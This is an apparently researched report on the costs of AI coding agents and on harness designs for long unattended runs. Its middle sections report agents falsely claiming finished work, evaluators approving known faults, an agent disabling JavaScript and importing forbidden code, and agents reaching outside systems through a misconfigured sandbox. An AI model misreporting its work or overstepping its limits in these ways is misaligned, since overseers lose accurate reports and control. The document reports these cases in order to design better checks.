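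Human review makes the success rate much more important. If a person checks every attempt at a cost of r, the cost per success becomes (c + r)/p. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, includes this review cost, allowing 20 seconds per attempt at $50 an hour, or about 28 cents. Code usually takes longer to check. Half an hour at the same wage costs $25, which raises the weak model's cost per success to $130 and the strong one's to $37.50. In this example, the strong model is cheaper per success once review costs more than 33 cents per attempt, or 24 seconds of a reviewer's time.

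Automatic tests can spare people from looking at most of the failures. Suppose that on top of the correct attempts, a fraction f of all attempts are false positives, and that a person reviews everything that passes the tests and catches every mistake. The cost per success is then:

(c + (p + f) × r) / p

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $1 | $5 |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% |
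| Cost per success without review | $5 | $6.25 |
| A person reviews every attempt | $130 | $37.50 |
| A person reviews what passes perfect tests | $30 | $31.25 |
| The tests also pass some wrong attempts (20% for the weak model, 5% for the strong) | $55 | $32.81 |

The two models cost nearly the same per finished task when the tests are perfect, but the weak model again costs more when they are imperfect, because half of its work that reaches the reviewer is wrong. Better tests can therefore save more money than a cheaper model does.

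The same reversal can occur with real agents. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5 on 277 programming tasks. Switching from high to low reasoning effort cut the cost by 45.5% and lowered the success rate from 74.7% to 65.1%. If only token costs are counted, low effort was about 37% cheaper per success. But if a high-effort attempt cost $2 and a person spent $25 reviewing each result, low effort would cost about $40 per success and high effort $36. Undetected mistakes have a similar effect. On difficult mathematics questions, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models that reason at length were the better choice once a wrong answer cost more than $0.20.

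The amount of review that agents' code needs in practice is less clear. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its engineers to double the number of changes they merged. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more comments from people. This suggests some extra effort, but much of the delay may be waiting, so it can't be converted into reviewers' wages. The share of the company's changes that at least one person reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Less human review lowers the visible cost of each change, but any extra mistakes that get through will cost money later.

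### Agents compared with human wages

A task that would take a person eight hours usually costs more to run with an agent than one that would take an hour. The longer task would also cost more in wages, so agents become less competitive only if their costs rise faster than the human time they replace. Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this was probably happening.

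Ord calculated an agent's "hourly" cost by dividing the cost of a task at the agent's time horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. The figures came from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as the spending limit per task rises. Each curve climbs and then flattens. Ord marked the point where a model was cheapest per human hour, and a later point where spending 10% more extended the time horizon by only 1%.

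At their cheapest points, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Close to the limit of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would mean that the best agents become able to do long jobs some time before people can afford to use them for those jobs.

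METR's data on individual runs support the opposite conclusion. The cost of a model's successful runs on tasks close to its time horizon can be estimated from the tokens used and compared with what a person would cost for the same task. For recent leading models, the median is about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend as time horizons grow from minutes to hours. A strict spending limit hardly slows the growth in time horizons either. They still double about every three months when a success counts only if the run costs less than one thirty-second of the human cost.

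The two calculations disagree because they use different amounts of money. Ord uses the spending limit at which a model reaches a given time horizon, while the other calculation uses what the agent actually spent on tasks of about that length. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to results on tasks of all lengths, so successes on much longer tasks raise it. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of an hour and a half with a limit of $10 per task. Raising the limit to $40 lets it finish a few eight-hour tasks, which raises its time horizon to two hours. Ord's method then gives $20 per hour ($40 divided by two hours), even if the agent completes a typical two-hour task for $2.

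In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but its time horizon reached that range only when the spending limit was above $10. Across the models, a calculation like Ord's gives hourly costs between 9 and 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the time horizon. Because that ratio varies so much, the method is also a poor way to estimate the trend.

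Ord also acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, which was unusually expensive. These estimates affected the models with the highest hourly costs, among others. A second METR chart, which counted tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others, but models with longer time horizons still tended to use more tokens.

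The 3% figure leaves out failed runs, and agents probably succeed more often on tasks that happen to be cheap. Including the failures changes little for most models but raises the cost of o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. The dollar amounts are also estimates, calculated by multiplying each run's tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices. This would overstate the cost of a run that mostly rereads cached text. Different models also used different harnesses, so small differences between models are unreliable.

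The cost of individual runs is the better guide for deciding whether to give an agent a particular job. Ord's figures are closer to the spending limit a user would have to accept to get a model's full measured ability. Neither calculation includes human review, which could easily cost more than the agent. For a two-hour task that would cost $240 in wages, an attempt at 3% of that costs $7.20. If half the attempts succeed, a finished task costs $14.40. If an engineer on the same wage also spends half an hour checking each attempt, the cost rises to about $134, or 56% of the cost of having a person do the task.

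### Where the money goes

Failed tasks take a disproportionate share of spending. Li and colleagues at Berkeley and Microsoft profiled Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 60 tasks from six software projects. The ten tasks that failed (17%) accounted for 32% of the cost, so a failed task cost about 2.4 times as much as a solved one on average. Bai and colleagues saw the same tendency when they compared the 100 tasks that all eight of their models failed with the tasks that all eight solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed tasks, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents lack a reliable way to recognize a task they can't do.

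Stopping failing runs early would save money if a harness could identify them, but neither repeated errors nor the number of steps was a dependable sign. In Li and colleagues' profile, 51% of the spending came after a run's first repeated error, but more than half of that spending went to runs that eventually succeeded, and 36 of the 50 successful runs repeated an error. In one project, failed runs averaged 45 steps and successful ones 20, but in another the averages were 36 and 31.

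The paper's system, TokenEconomizer, watches for these signs and uses a model to judge whether the agent is stuck. If so, it first prompts the agent to try something else, and stops the run only if the problem continues. Used alone, this saved 5 to 7% of spending with Claude Code, far less than the share that went to failed tasks.

The system saved more by shortening what the agent rereads. The harness had been sending descriptions of 23 tools at every step, though no project used more than seven of them. Removing tools that seemed irrelevant saved 13 to 18%. In a separate test, adding short notes about each project, such as which command runs its tests, saved 12 to 14%, since agents had been working out the same facts for each task. With all three methods together, the average cost fell by 18 to 31% across five combinations of agent and model, including the system's own costs. The success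 rate rose in four of the five combinations and fell by one percentage point in the other. Simpler tools with fixed rules were less dependable. One that gave the agent a map of the code cut costs by 20% in one project and raised them by 31% in another.

Agents can also cost money while they wait. Suppose an agent with a history of 200,000 tokens starts a set of tests that takes an hour. If it checks for results every minute, it rereads 12 million tokens, which costs $3.60 at the cached price used above. A harness that waits for the tests to finish needs to query the model only once. Even if the cache has expired by then and the provider charges full price for the history, that query costs $0.60. Over a night of slow tests, the frequent checks could cost more than the programming.

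*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that users can substantially reduce token use, and therefore the bill, on some tasks by describing them carefully. The bill is harder to predict. When Bai and colleagues had the same agent attempt a task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The extra spending often didn't improve the result. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off, and in the expensive runs the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

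Neither people nor models predicted the cost well. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. The models' estimates of their own token use, made before starting, had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to guess too low. A hard spending limit is therefore safer than an estimate for an unattended run.

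### Company budgets

This unpredictability makes agents hard to sell for a flat monthly fee. A subscription works for a chatbot because most customers use a limited and fairly predictable number of tokens, but one customer's agents can use thousands of times as many tokens as another's conversations. Charging by use moves the risk of an expensive failure to the customer, but Bai and colleagues expect it to remain the most practical arrangement until someone finds a better way to predict costs.

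Several large companies struggled to control or justify their spending on AI coding tools in 2026. Agarwal and colleagues cite press reports that Uber used up its annual budget for these tools in four months. Its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and finished features "is not there yet". Salesforce had set minimum monthly spending targets for its engineers, and a Meta employee had built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. By June, some companies were limiting what each employee could spend. Amazon later shut down its own leaderboard and called token use a "deeply flawed" measure of how well teams used AI.

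JetBrains had no spending target, so its records are more informative about ordinary use. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 of its engineers for five weeks and compared their token use with their commits (saved sets of code changes). In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (10th percentile). The engineers chose how much to use the agents, so these figures do not show what would happen if a company doubled everyone's budget.

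Up to about two fifths of the token use did not vary with the week's commits, but it was not necessarily wasted, because it includes research, planning and prototypes as well as failed work. In a separate survey of JetBrains employees, technical staff reported using coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations. They reported a median saving of 10 hours in the past week. But such reports can be badly wrong. In a trial with early 2025 tools, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Just over half of those who answered the JetBrains survey had also handled work from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. This took an average of 1.6 hours a week, which does not appear on an AI bill.

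One company told its engineers to double their merged changes. They roughly met the target, but the company's AI spending rose at least 20-fold even as token prices fell, so it spent at least nine times as much on AI per merged change. At JetBrains, a new leading model accounted for 45% of all token use within two weeks of its arrival, and engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with it. A budget based on last month's use can therefore be too small as soon as a better model appears.

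Limiting each person's spending is a crude response. It would mainly affect the heaviest third of JetBrains users, who accounted for 79% of the tokens, but a larger share of their use was related to commits than that of lighter users. Agarwal and colleagues recommend first making each call cheaper, by caching, shortening the history and sending routine work to less expensive models. They also suggest recording which task each session served. Without that record, a company can't calculate the cost of a finished task from what it paid for tokens.

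## How an agent is kept working for hours or days

An agent's loop ends when the model outputs a message without a tool call. For a longer run, the harness adds an outer loop. As *The Coming Loop* explains, when the inner loop ends, the harness decides whether to continue the session, start a fresh one with a changed context, or send the task to another machine. The outer loop can be a single line of code, but it doesn't ensure that the agent is still doing useful work after many hours.

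### What goes wrong in a bare loop

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, began with the simplest method. Lin asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan for a web browser and then kept telling it to continue. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the model wrote small pieces of code well but lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on complicated details, and often reported success when the browser was far from finished.

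One problem is that models tend to work less well as their context window fills, even before it is full. *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, the essay that gave the simplest outer loop its name, reports that Claude 3.7's output got worse at about 150,000 tokens, although its advertised window was 200,000. Some models also end their work early when they get near what they treat as their limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" and found that it was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

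An agent may also take on too much at once. In late 2025 Anthropic had agents build a copy of its chat website. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes how the agents tended to attempt the whole site in one go and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session found half-written code with no explanation, and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the site to run again. Later in the project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the site already worked and declare the job done.

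Long runs can damage working code too. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that when the compiler was nearly complete, new features frequently broke old ones. Agents also write the same function twice when they search for the existing version and miss it, perhaps because they searched for the wrong word. Placeholder code, which compiles but doesn't work, is harder to notice. One example is a record button that lights up without recording any sound.

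### Carrying the work forward

Replacing a long history with a summary, usually called compaction, is the least disruptive remedy because the agent continues its work in the same session. However, the summary can leave out a decision that matters ten hours later. Compaction was also not enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up its work early.

The harness can instead end the session and start a new agent with an empty context and a set of written notes. Anthropic found that this stopped Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early. It takes more work, because every new agent has to read the notes and find its way around the code, and anything missing from the notes is lost. Opus 4.5 was much less prone to wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the restarts for it and went back to compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* treats this as an example of how a harness's assumptions about what a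 model can't do may be false for the next model.

The notes need some organization. For OpenAI's 25-hour design tool, Choi kept four files. The first held the specification and the conditions for finishing the work, and it stayed fixed so that the agent would not build something impressive but wrong. The second divided the work into milestones, each with commands to check it. The third told the agent how to work, including a rule to repair any failed check before moving on. The fourth recorded progress and the reasons for decisions. At Cursor, Lin told agents to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to the end, which keeps old and contradictory entries from piling up.

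A task list with tests deals with both overreach and early declarations of success. For the chat website, the first session wrote a list of more than 200 features. One entry required the "new chat" button to create a fresh conversation. To check it, the agent had to click the button, look for the welcome screen, and confirm that the conversation appeared in the sidebar. Every feature started marked as failing, so later sessions could see what remained, and they were instructed to make progress in small steps. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. The format doesn't stop an agent from marking a broken feature as working.

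Version control limits the damage from a mistake. The agent saves a commit after each piece of work, with a message describing the change. A new session can read these messages to learn the project's recent history, and if the code stops working, a person or the harness can go back to the last good version. The Ralph Wiggum essay warns that owners will sometimes wake up to code that doesn't compile. They then have to either discard the night's last changes or write new prompts to fix them.

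Saved versions are useful only if some of them work. Anthropic's guide to scientific work suggests telling the agent to run the tests before every commit and never to commit code that breaks them. Carlini had software enforce the rule, so that a new commit could not break existing code even if the agent ignored its instructions.

The remaining remedy is a separate agent that judges the work. Anthropic found that agents asked to assess their own output confidently praise it, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. In early trials, Anthropic's separate evaluator was also too lenient. It tested superficially, and when it found real faults, it argued that they were minor and approved the work anyway. Anthropic corrected this over several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs, finding judgments that a person would not have made, and changing its instructions. Anthropic still considers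 adjusting a separate evaluator much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

### Five designs for one project

The main designs combine these remedies in different ways.

| Design | What happens to the context | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ralph Wiggum loop | Fresh for every task | Compiler and tests, with a person watching |
| Anthropic's initializer and coder | Fresh for every session | The coder, using the feature list |
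| Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator | One long session with compaction | A separate evaluator that uses the program |
| OpenAI's goal mode | The same session continues | The working model, which must cite evidence |
| Harness-of-Harness | Fresh for every role in every round | A separate tester that can't edit the code |

**The Ralph Wiggum loop**, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, is one line of shell script that starts new agents with the same prompt in an endless loop. Each agent reads the specification and a plan file, chooses the most important item, builds it, tests that part of the program, updates the plan and saves a commit. Only the files carry over from one agent to the next. The programmer who devised the loop used it to create a programming language. He repeatedly deleted the plan and had agents write a new one by comparing the code with the specification.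 The agents had no such check on the specification, which defined one keyword in two conflicting ways. This wasted a lot of time before the programmer noticed the error a month into the project.

**Anthropic's initializer and coder** add a setup session to the start of this scheme. In it, the initializer writes the feature list, a script that starts the program, a progress file and the first commit. A coding agent runs every later session. It starts by reading the progress file and finishes by leaving the code in a state that another programmer could build on. The design therefore needs a good description of the product from the start.

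The next setup used **a planner, a generator and an evaluator**. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out most technical detail, since a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. Before each feature, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator has to agree. For a level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would and fails the work if any grade is too low.

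Anthropic compared this design with a single agent, giving both the same one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked right, but characters in the game did not respond to the controls. In the three agents' version, the game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. Each design was run only once, and $200 would have paid for 22 runs of the single agent, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the design.

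With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the feature-by-feature rounds and had the evaluator check the work at the end. The new version spent about four hours and $124 on a music production program, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After a round of repairs, the record button still didn't capture any sound. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the job is beyond what the model does reliably alone.

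**OpenAI's goal mode** builds an outer loop into Codex. It appeared on 30 April 2026 and became generally available on 21 May, according to *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (2026). The user states a result, the evidence that would prove it, and what must not get worse. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives the example of bringing a checkout page's response time below 120 milliseconds while the tests keep passing. When the model finishes a turn, the harness prompts it to continue if the goal is still active, the budget has not run out and the user has not typed anything. If the next turn contains no tool call, the harness stops prompting automatically, so that the model can't keep generating text for hours without taking any action.

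The prompt also requires the model to compare the goal with concrete evidence before marking it complete. If the response time has fallen from 180 to 135 milliseconds but the target is lower, the work is not done. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes the feature as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop, but unlike that loop, it keeps the same session. The model also checks its own work, which is safer when the goal is a measured response time than when it is something like the quality of a design.

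**Harness-of-Harness** puts three roles around an existing agent. In each round, a planner chooses a small addition, a developer builds it, and a tester examines the result. Only the developer can change the software. The next round's planner receives the code and the tester's report. The same model fills all three roles and stays fixed.

The reported gains depend on what they are compared with. Hu's largest figure, 82.86%, is the relative gain in win rate for the Pi agent with the model MiniMax-M3, which rose from 35% to 64% on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of large programming jobs. A win means beating another of the study's 12 combinations of agent and method, so the rate depends on the competition. Codex with three rounds of Harness-of-Harness won 71% of the time against that field but only 39% in a separate comparison with its own earlier and later versions. On ProgramBench, where agents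 rebuild a program and hidden tests check its behavior, Codex improved from 60.4% of tests passed to 66.5%, a relative gain of 10%.

All these figures compare three rounds of Harness-of-Harness with one ordinary pass by the same agent. For GameCraft-Bench, in which agents build small games, Hu also told the agent to continue for two more passes without Harness-of-Harness.

| Codex with GPT-5.5 on GameCraft-Bench | Score | Million tokens per task |
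|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, one pass | 49.6 | 2.6 |
| Plain agent, three passes | 58.2 | 6.3 |
| Harness-of-Harness, one round | 59.7 | 2.9 |
| Harness-of-Harness, two rounds | 64.8 | 5.7 |
| Harness-of-Harness, three rounds | 71.5 | 8.4 |

The gain from three rounds drops from 44% to 23% when the comparison is with three plain passes, so just telling the agent to keep going would have produced about two fifths of the original improvement. The rest seems to come from the design, since two rounds beat three plain passes while using fewer tokens. Nearly half of the total gain appeared in the first round, before any tester's report could have influenced the code, so that part must have come from the planning and the instructions given to the developer.

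Hu also removed parts of the design one at a time. Keeping the first plan for all three rounds lowered the score by 8.1 points, and withholding the tester's reports from the planner lowered it by 6.3. Rebuilding the game from scratch each round lowered it by 7.9 points and used about a third more tokens. These results cover one model and one kind of software, but they suggest that the code and the tester's reports need to carry over from one round to the next, and that the plan needs to be revised each round.

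### Many agents on one project

A single agent would take too long to build something like a browser. Several agents working on the same code can go faster, as long as they don't choose the same task or overwrite one another's changes.

For the C compiler, Carlini ran 16 agents, each in a Ralph loop with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent created a text file named after it in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system rejected the later claim, and the agent that made it had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' and deleted the file. No agent was in charge. The method worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one.

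It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini divided the problem with the help of GCC, an established compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and the script could narrow it down. Each agent got a different selection, so they could again work on different bugs.

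Cursor needed several attempts to coordinate its agents. In the earliest design, agents with equal status shared one file listing everyone's work, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's agents may have avoided this because each of their locks covered one task instead of the whole list. Without locks, Cursor's agents spent less time waiting, but Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and that no agent took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

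Lin then gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another cycle. But each cycle lasted until its slowest worker finished, and the plan couldn't change before then. Merging the planner and executor made the system more flexible but gave one agent too much to do. It began doing the workers' jobs, stopped launching new agents, and claimed that the project was complete.

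In the final design, a main planner divides the project into areas and gives each to another planner, which can divide its area again. The main planner writes no code. A worker takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the code, and reports to the planner that requested the task. The report covers the finished work, any concerns, and any departures from the plan, so the planner can adjust.

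This system peaked at around 1,000 commits an hour. At its largest, it ran about 2,000 agents at once, roughly 300 to a machine, as Lin told Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. The project had nearly 30,000 commits in all, so even if the agents made every one of them during the main week, they averaged fewer than 180 an hour that week, far below the peak.

Cursor and Carlini dealt with errors in opposite ways. Cursor let agents commit code with small faults, because when it required every commit to be correct, one mistyped name could hold up the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it. An agent that checked and merged everyone's work also became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it. Carlini tightened the checks as the compiler matured. Delays were probably the bigger problem for Cursor, which had hundreds of agents working on a project at an early stage, whereas a new fault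 in Carlini's nearly finished compiler could break more working code. Cursor's method leaves faults to fix at the end, and Lin suggests having an agent repair a copy of the code before each release.

### What the long runs produced

| Run | Length and tokens | Output | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's design tool, February 2026 | 25 hours, about 13 million tokens | 30,000 lines | Not ready for production |
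| Anthropic's C compiler, February 2026 | Two weeks, about 2.1 billion tokens, just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines | Slow compiled programs, and needs GCC for part of its work |
| Cursor's browser, January 2026 | About a week, trillions of tokens | Over 1 million lines | JavaScript switched off, slow to show pages |
| Harness-of-Harness game, September 2026 | Several days, 70 rounds | A five-minute shooting game | 16 unresolved issues |

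The token counts may not measure the same thing. Thirteen million tokens is very low for a 25-hour run, since a 200-step run can easily read more than 40 million when rereading is included. The design tool's figure probably leaves out cached text. Choi supplied the specification and an empty folder. The resulting tool let several people edit a design at once, comment on it, restore earlier versions and export it as code.

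The compiler took roughly 2,000 sessions to build, at about $10 each. It can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimization turned off. One early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs also has to fit in 32 kilobytes, and the compiler's code for it was over 60, so it hands that stage to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the fixes kept breaking other things. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

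Carlini wrote none of the compiler but spent most of the effort on the agents' environment, finding good test suites, writing scripts to build real programs, and adding tests whenever the agents made a new kind of mistake. The tests printed only a few lines and put the details in a separate log, so that the output would not fill the model's context. The agents could not track time and would run tests for hours, so a fast option ran only a 1% or 10% sample of the tests. The project also had decades of existing tests and a finished compiler to compare against, which most new software doesn't have.

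For the browser, people supplied the official web standards and reference images of correctly displayed pages, which agents compared with screenshots of their own results. Nobody could steer a run once it had started, but Lin's team rewrote the instructions between runs. An early instruction to implement the standards had led agents to spend much of their effort on features that hardly any website uses. Agents prioritized speed only when the instructions mentioned it and the harness enforced time limits. An early, simpler version of the browser had a structure that could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification.

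In a demonstration, the browser, which Cursor never meant for real use, loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN in usable form, though slowly. JavaScript, the language that makes most pages interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building that part. The agents were supposed to write the browser from scratch, but they had brought in an existing layout library and JavaScript engine. One agent explained that it needed the engine to continue its own work and that somebody should replace it later.

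After 46 hours, the screen in the same demonstration showed that one group of agents working on page styling had sent the models about 12.9 billion tokens and received 514 million. At the illustrative prices used earlier ($0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $15 for output), that would cost about $11,600 even if every input token came from the cache.

The Harness-of-Harness game had the most detailed starting document for its size, which specified a bomb-defusal mission with two control points, 18 enemies and two endings. People also gave the agents a game engine, tools for generating images and 3D objects, and guidance on testing. After that, they only restored network and model access when it failed. Over 70 rounds, the testers recorded 81 issues and the agents closed 65 of them. Seventeen issues were reopened because a later change broke something that had already passed, so the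 agents regularly broke working code even with a separate tester in every round.

In late 2026, people also used these methods for ordinary work on smaller projects. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which Claude Code added 11 features to a phone app in 14.6 hours, an average of one every 80 minutes. A managing agent approved each plan and started a new agent to carry it out. The new agent had to provide tests and a screen recording as proof, and two AI reviewers built on different companies' models then checked the change.

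The model was working for only 26% of that time. Tests, builds, checks in a simulated phone and idle periods took up most of the rest. An infinitely fast model would have shortened the run by only about a quarter, while changes Blahunka made afterwards doubled the number of features in the next run. Cursor ran into a similar limit when hundreds of agents compiled the browser at once and overloaded the machine's disk. Dividing the code into separate parts made the system several times faster.

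Some projects last for months, with people directing the agents between tasks. *What a User Story Actually Costs in a Dark Code Factory* (Martin, 2026) describes an application of 861,601 lines that took 779 merged changes between March and July. A team at OpenAI spent five months on a product that had daily users inside the company, and Codex wrote every line. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) estimates that this took a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have, though there was no matching project to compare it with.

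Others have tried to work without tests or human review of the code. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* reports that an agent working from a detailed specification successfully restructured 189 files in a program of 717,000 lines, a change the program's owner had thought infeasible without a rewrite. No existing tests covered the new behavior. This is a single case, and the person who ran the project also judged whether it succeeded.

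### Permissions, isolation and spending limits

Carlini's agents ran without asking for approval, as agents on long unattended runs usually must. Each worked without internet access in its own container, a closed environment with separate files. One agent accidentally issued a command that stopped every shell process, including the one running its own loop. Because the agent was in a container, this ended only its own work, but on Carlini's own computer the command could have stopped other jobs as well.

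A container protects the machine but not the project. The agents that switched off JavaScript and imported a JavaScript engine had permission to do both. Those decisions were reasonable for one worker, but a supervisor might have objected within minutes. During a long run, people need a way to notice such choices and respond. Anthropic's guide to scientific work suggests a file of instructions that the harness checks from time to time and adds to the agent's context, so a colleague can redirect the run without stopping it.

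Limits work better in the harness, the software around the model, than in the prompt. Harness-of-Harness gives the tester read-only access to the code instead of relying on an instruction to leave it alone. In goal mode, the model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it. Commercial tools have been adding controls as runs get longer. In one week of August 2026, Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic each extended how long their agents could run unattended and added a trust prompt to control what the agents could do, according to the *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026).

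The isolation can fail. In September 2026, Anthropic described agents that had reached real outside systems through a misconfigured test environment. This is a good reason to check what an agent can actually reach before leaving it to run alone.

An unattended agent can also spend far more than its owner expects. In November 2026, a single prompt to a Claude Code agent started a run that lasted 23 hours and used 3.57 billion tokens, as rulestack reports in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*. About two thirds of the tokens went to 22 helper agents that the main agent kept running. Even at $0.30 per million tokens, the run would have cost over $1,000. A spending limit should therefore cover all the agents together, since 22 helpers with a limit of $100 each can still spend $2,200.

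The harness also needs a rule for what the agent does when its budget runs out. In goal mode, the agent starts no new work, summarizes its progress and any blockers, and names the next useful step. It does not mark the goal as complete. The owner can then decide whether to increase the budget without having to work out where the agent stopped.

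## How well agents plan and use tools over many steps

Agents can complete long jobs, such as building a compiler, because they catch and repair most of their errors. A run of several hours contains hundreds of steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and never repaired an error, and a single error ruined the job, it would complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

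### How errors build up

Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing n steps with no unrepaired error is:

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors, one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and a 500-step task succeeds about 61% of the time.

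| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a run whose length in steps is roughly 0.69 divided by its rate of unrepaired errors per step. If it makes an error on 1% of steps, that length is 69 steps with no repairs and about 690 when it repairs 90% of its errors. Halving the rate of unrepaired errors doubles the length, whether the agent makes fewer errors or repairs more of them. Small improvements in a model can therefore make much longer jobs possible.

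An agent can only repair errors that it notices. A compiler reports a misspelled function name at once, and the repair takes a step or two. A poor choice of database may cause no trouble until 300 steps later, when much of the program depends on it. Planning errors often stay hidden in this way, and a few of them can do more harm than hundreds of small slips. In a hypothetical 500-step job, an agent makes a slip on 1% of steps and repairs 99% of those slips. The job also depends on one early design decision, which the agent gets right 70% of the time. The job then succeeds about 67% of the time, and the design decision causes most of the failures.

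Carrying out a plan is a separate skill from making one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the first skill by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed. Each model had a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn it received more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller models, even those that were perfect on the first turn.

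Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because of the models' earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, the models made more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The test involved no tools or planning, so it shows only that by 2025 the best models could follow simple instructions over many steps.

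### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Ord proposed a simple model of longer tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would need. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

success = 2^(−t/h)

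Here t is how long the task takes a person and h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% reliable only on tasks of under a minute.

One would expect a constant failure rate if a long task were a chain of similar parts and the agent had to get every part right. Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data on agents fairly well. People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than the model predicted, perhaps because people are better at recovering from mistakes.

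The alternative is a failure rate that changes during the task. Adding one number, k, to the formula allows for this:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. The risk per minute falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

GPT-5's results suggest that its failure rate falls as a task goes on. METR originally estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as quoted by tdo (2025) in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. With a constant failure rate, the 80% figure would have been 44 minutes. Both estimates fit a k of about 0.67.

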